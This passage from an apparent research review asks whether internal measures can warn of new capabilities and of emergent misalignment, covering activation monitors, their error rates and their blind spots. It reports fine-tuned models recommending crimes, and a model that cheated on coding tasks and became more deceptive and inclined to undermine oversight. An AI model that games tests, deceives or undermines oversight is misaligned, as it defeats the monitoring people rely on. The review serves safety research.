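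There is also evidence for gradual formation outside modular addition. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which many attention heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour and together produced a sharp change in the model's performance. In another study they cite, attention circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, before its performance improved rapidly. The main evidence against the premise is Lavie and colleagues' theory of abrupt transitions, but it does not describe the steps within a single training run.

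A structure that forms gradually doesn't necessarily change before the behaviour does. If the two improve together, an ordinary behavioural test will detect the change as early as examining the structure would. The structure comes first only if something holds the behaviour back, as memorised answers do in grokking. There is no general reason to expect such an obstacle for a capability picked at random, so the argument has to assume one, and its supporters rarely state that assumption.

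The premise about measurement is the hardest to defend for a capability nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders give more specific information than general measures, but a feature's label describes the text that activates it, not how the model will later use the feature. An observer who found a feature for the carry might conclude that the model represented something about pairs of bits, without guessing that it was about to learn addition.

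The crosscoder studies of Pythia suggest that unfamiliar features are not rare. This weakens the argument that an observer needs only a reason to investigate, and could write new tests after noticing such a feature.

In language models, the measured leads of internal changes over behaviour are mostly short or uncertain. The timing requirement is easier to meet when no test for the capability exists, because a warning then only has to come before the model is in use. Stopping the capability from forming still requires a real lead.

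### How researchers chose the cases

In most of these studies, researchers started with a sudden rise in performance they already knew about and looked for an internal change that came before it. If 10 capabilities in 100 improve suddenly after a detectable structural change, and researchers study only those 10, every published case will show the structural change coming first, even though the other 90 don't fit the pattern.

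Selection also affects the measures and the training runs. Researchers usually derive the measures from finished networks, and they tend to leave out runs where the capability never appeared. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition in advance, and that any early-warning signal needs this kind of test before anyone can rely on it.

A biased choice of tasks does not make the individual findings false. The modular addition circuit, for example, did grow during the plateau. But because of that bias, the published cases cannot be used to estimate how common the pattern is. It could even be more common than they suggest, if researchers studied the few transitions large enough to see and many similar ones went unnoticed in the average loss.

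In a fair test, researchers would fix the internal measure and the alarm rule before training began. A separate team, unable to see the alarms, would write tests for a broad sample of capabilities and run them on every checkpoint. The researchers would then count the capabilities that appeared without an alarm and the alarms that no capability followed. Because the sample would include capabilities that improved gradually or never appeared, the test would estimate how often the pattern holds. It would still miss capabilities that the separate team did not think of, but the researchers monitoring the internal measure would at least not know what to expect.

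### Structure found without a known target

Kangaslahti and colleagues come closest to searching without choosing a skill in advance. They contrast their method with the usual top-down approach, in which researchers pick a skill and look for sudden changes in it. Their method splits the loss by direction and groups the examples, and the researchers then look for what each group has in common.

Suppose that during one stretch of training, movement in direction A lowers the loss on an example by 0.3 while movement in direction B raises it by 0.3. The example's loss stays flat, even though its loss along direction A has fallen sharply. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples by their loss along individual directions in a model that learned three-digit addition, 35.5 per cent of the groups contained what they call a hidden breakthrough, an acceleration that began after the average loss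 had levelled off at about step 1,000. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, no group contained one. In the purest group, 97 per cent of the examples involved carrying a digit.

In a repeat of the analysis on a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions kept had at least one group that could be described with no more than two parts of speech. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This suggests that a search without a target can find patterns that people recognise. But the labels came from grammatical templates, so a skill that didn't match a template would have been harder to name.

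These breakthroughs are not evidence that structure comes before behaviour, because the method starts from the model's loss, which is an output measure, and divides it among directions in the weights. By definition, a hidden breakthrough also comes after most of the fall in average loss. It might still come before an improvement in some narrower skill, such as carrying, but showing that would require scoring the skill separately and comparing when the two changes happened.

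The method also relies on hindsight. Kangaslahti and colleagues collected directions from checkpoints throughout training, discarded those along which the loss had risen by the end, and grouped complete loss curves. Someone could try the method partway through a run, but might not be able to tell a lasting improvement from a temporary swing. It requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the researchers have tried it only on small models.

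In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that nobody had described before. They studied transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. They calculated a learning coefficient for each attention head, varying only that head's weights, rather than one for the whole network. They also calculated the coefficient on particular kinds of text, such as computer code. The resulting curves grouped the heads by function, even though the calculation uses no information about what a head does.

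The new circuit helps predict multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have gaps, such as "neither … nor". A single head can handle some short multigrams, but longer ones may require heads in different layers to work together. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues suspected that this cooperation would displace what the heads had learned about simpler sequences. To test this, they calculated each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler sequences.

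They were therefore testing a hypothesis, although the circuit was new. They expected the cooperation to begin in the third of five training stages because that is roughly when a two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They inferred when the structure forms from a change in behaviour, so their reasoning cannot show that the structure came first. The discovery supports the premise that researchers can detect structure without already knowing the mechanism, but it neither supports nor undermines the premise about timing.

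### Emergent misalignment

The closest real example of an unanticipated capability is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the discovery was an accident.

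Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, as reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Developers already knew that models could give harmful answers, so the surprise was mainly the form these answers took and the fact that this training caused them.

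Emergent misalignment is also a change in what a model tends to do, not a new skill from pretraining. GPT-4o could presumably describe a Ponzi scheme before fine-tuning made it more likely to recommend one. The change was easy to reverse, since 35 steps of training on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. This is therefore evidence about whether internal monitoring can catch a surprising change in behaviour, and only indirectly about whether it can catch a new ability.

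Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the harmful fine-tuning, then amplified each one in the original model to see whether its answers became malicious. They identified ten features that strongly affected misalignment, causing it when amplified and reducing it when suppressed. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona feature, responds to passages in which morally questionable characters speak.

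They then varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The internal change therefore needed much less bad data than the behavioural one, but the experiment gives no lead time or lead ratio in training steps, because each result comes from a separate model at the end of fine-tuning.

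Part of this lead may also come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it passed a strict threshold. A model whose answers had become slightly worse could still have scored zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

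Wang and colleagues also used the behaviour to choose features, keeping those that changed the misalignment score. To see how far they could get without this knowledge, they ranked features only by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were among the top 100. Someone reading that list might well have become suspicious, but Wang and colleagues do not know how an unsupervised method would determine which of those features affect behaviour.

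Another result comes closer to testing behaviour that nobody anticipated. The toxic persona feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test. Broader tests found that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight. The feature had been chosen for a different kind of misbehaviour, so this is evidence that a monitor can detect kinds its designers did not have in mind. It does not show that the feature changed before the deception began.

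### The order of events during fine-tuning

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden internal change during misaligned fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They simplified the adapter until it affected the model along only a single direction. Wang and colleagues report that, across these experiments, models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent.

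Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how Turner and colleagues measured the internal change. If v_t is the list of adapter weights at step t, the measure is

turn(t) = cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states, with a matching change in the adapter. One measure of how the weights change direction during training equals −1 if they are moving in a straight line, 0 if they make a right-angled turn, and 1 if they double back. An observer can calculate it with a delay of only five steps, without knowing anything about misalignment. Researchers began to use it in this setting after they knew about the behaviour, but the measure is general.

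Rao and colleagues found no consistent connection between the measure and misalignment when they repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-weight model trained on risky financial advice. The measure spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not match the change in misalignment. When they later alternated between good and bad advice, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. They also report that misalignment jumped as soon as training on the risky advice began, which suggests that the behaviour changed before the spike.

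One weakness of their comparison is that the spike comes from a run with one simple adapter, while the misalignment scores come from a run with larger adapters throughout the model. Even so, the repeated peaks in later phases are a problem for using the measure as an alarm. Their work also shows that behavioural results can easily mislead. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, but most of this effect disappeared when they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones.

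Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on timing in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing the activations when the model was told to show the trait with those when it was told to do the opposite. Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activations had moved along the seven directions.

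A monitor trained on earlier fine-tuning runs used these seven numbers to estimate the misalignment rate. It raised an alarm if the estimate was above 6 per cent, the threshold for dangerous behaviour. On three new datasets, it missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints but gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, so the median lead ratio was 1.

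These figures agree with the error counts. The monitor raised five alarms at checkpoints that were still below the threshold, all in runs that later crossed it. If those five are the early warnings and the four missed checkpoints are the late ones, the net gain across 24 runs is one checkpoint, or 10 steps, which averages 0.4 steps per run.

The lack of a lead is partly due to the design. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect version would cross the threshold exactly when the behaviour did. A monitor trained to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later would give earlier warnings if the activations contain the necessary information, but this experiment does not show whether they do. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a related study that would track internal measures and answers together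 throughout fine-tuning, with harmless training runs for comparison.

Nghiem and colleagues also compared the seven traits with measures that depend less on knowing what to look for. The table gives the results for the version of each monitor they highlight.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
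| Seven main directions of change in the activations | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the change in the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The general measures did worse even though every monitor in the table had learned from earlier runs with known misalignment rates. No such runs would exist for a behaviour nobody had seen before. The size of the internal change is also a poor guide without such runs. In one model, training on safe advice about extreme sports changed the activations 72 per cent as much as training on dangerous advice, but caused almost no misalignment.

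### Structure from before fine-tuning

Several studies find signs of emergent misalignment in a model before the harmful fine-tuning begins. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trace the relevant features to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. This removes one form of hindsight, because the directions do not come from a model that already misbehaves.

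In one sense this is the longest lead of all, since the structure dates from pretraining. But its presence is a weak warning, because the same directions are presumably present in models never fine-tuned on bad advice. Only a change in how strongly the model uses them could indicate that misalignment is developing.

Li and colleagues show that the original model's activations predict where misalignment will appear after fine-tuning. They used these activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model, although many other layers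 also showed the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations before fine-tuning help predict how well aligned the answers will be afterwards.

This predicts which prompts will produce harmful answers, but not when. It also assumes that someone already suspects the training data. Li and colleagues used only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and they scored the answers for malice. A developer who didn't suspect the data would know that some prompts were close to it, but not that this closeness was dangerous.

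Li and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of bad training data change models internally in the same way, by comparing the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different models. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment increased. A detector built from either the medical-advice or the insecure-code model could therefore fail on the other, even though both models show emergent misalignment.

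The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built had a similar limit. When they left three harmful-advice datasets out of its training, it missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, the only remaining dataset that had made all four models dangerous, it missed 68 per cent. The monitor could detect misalignment from an unfamiliar dataset as long as its training had included enough clear examples from others.
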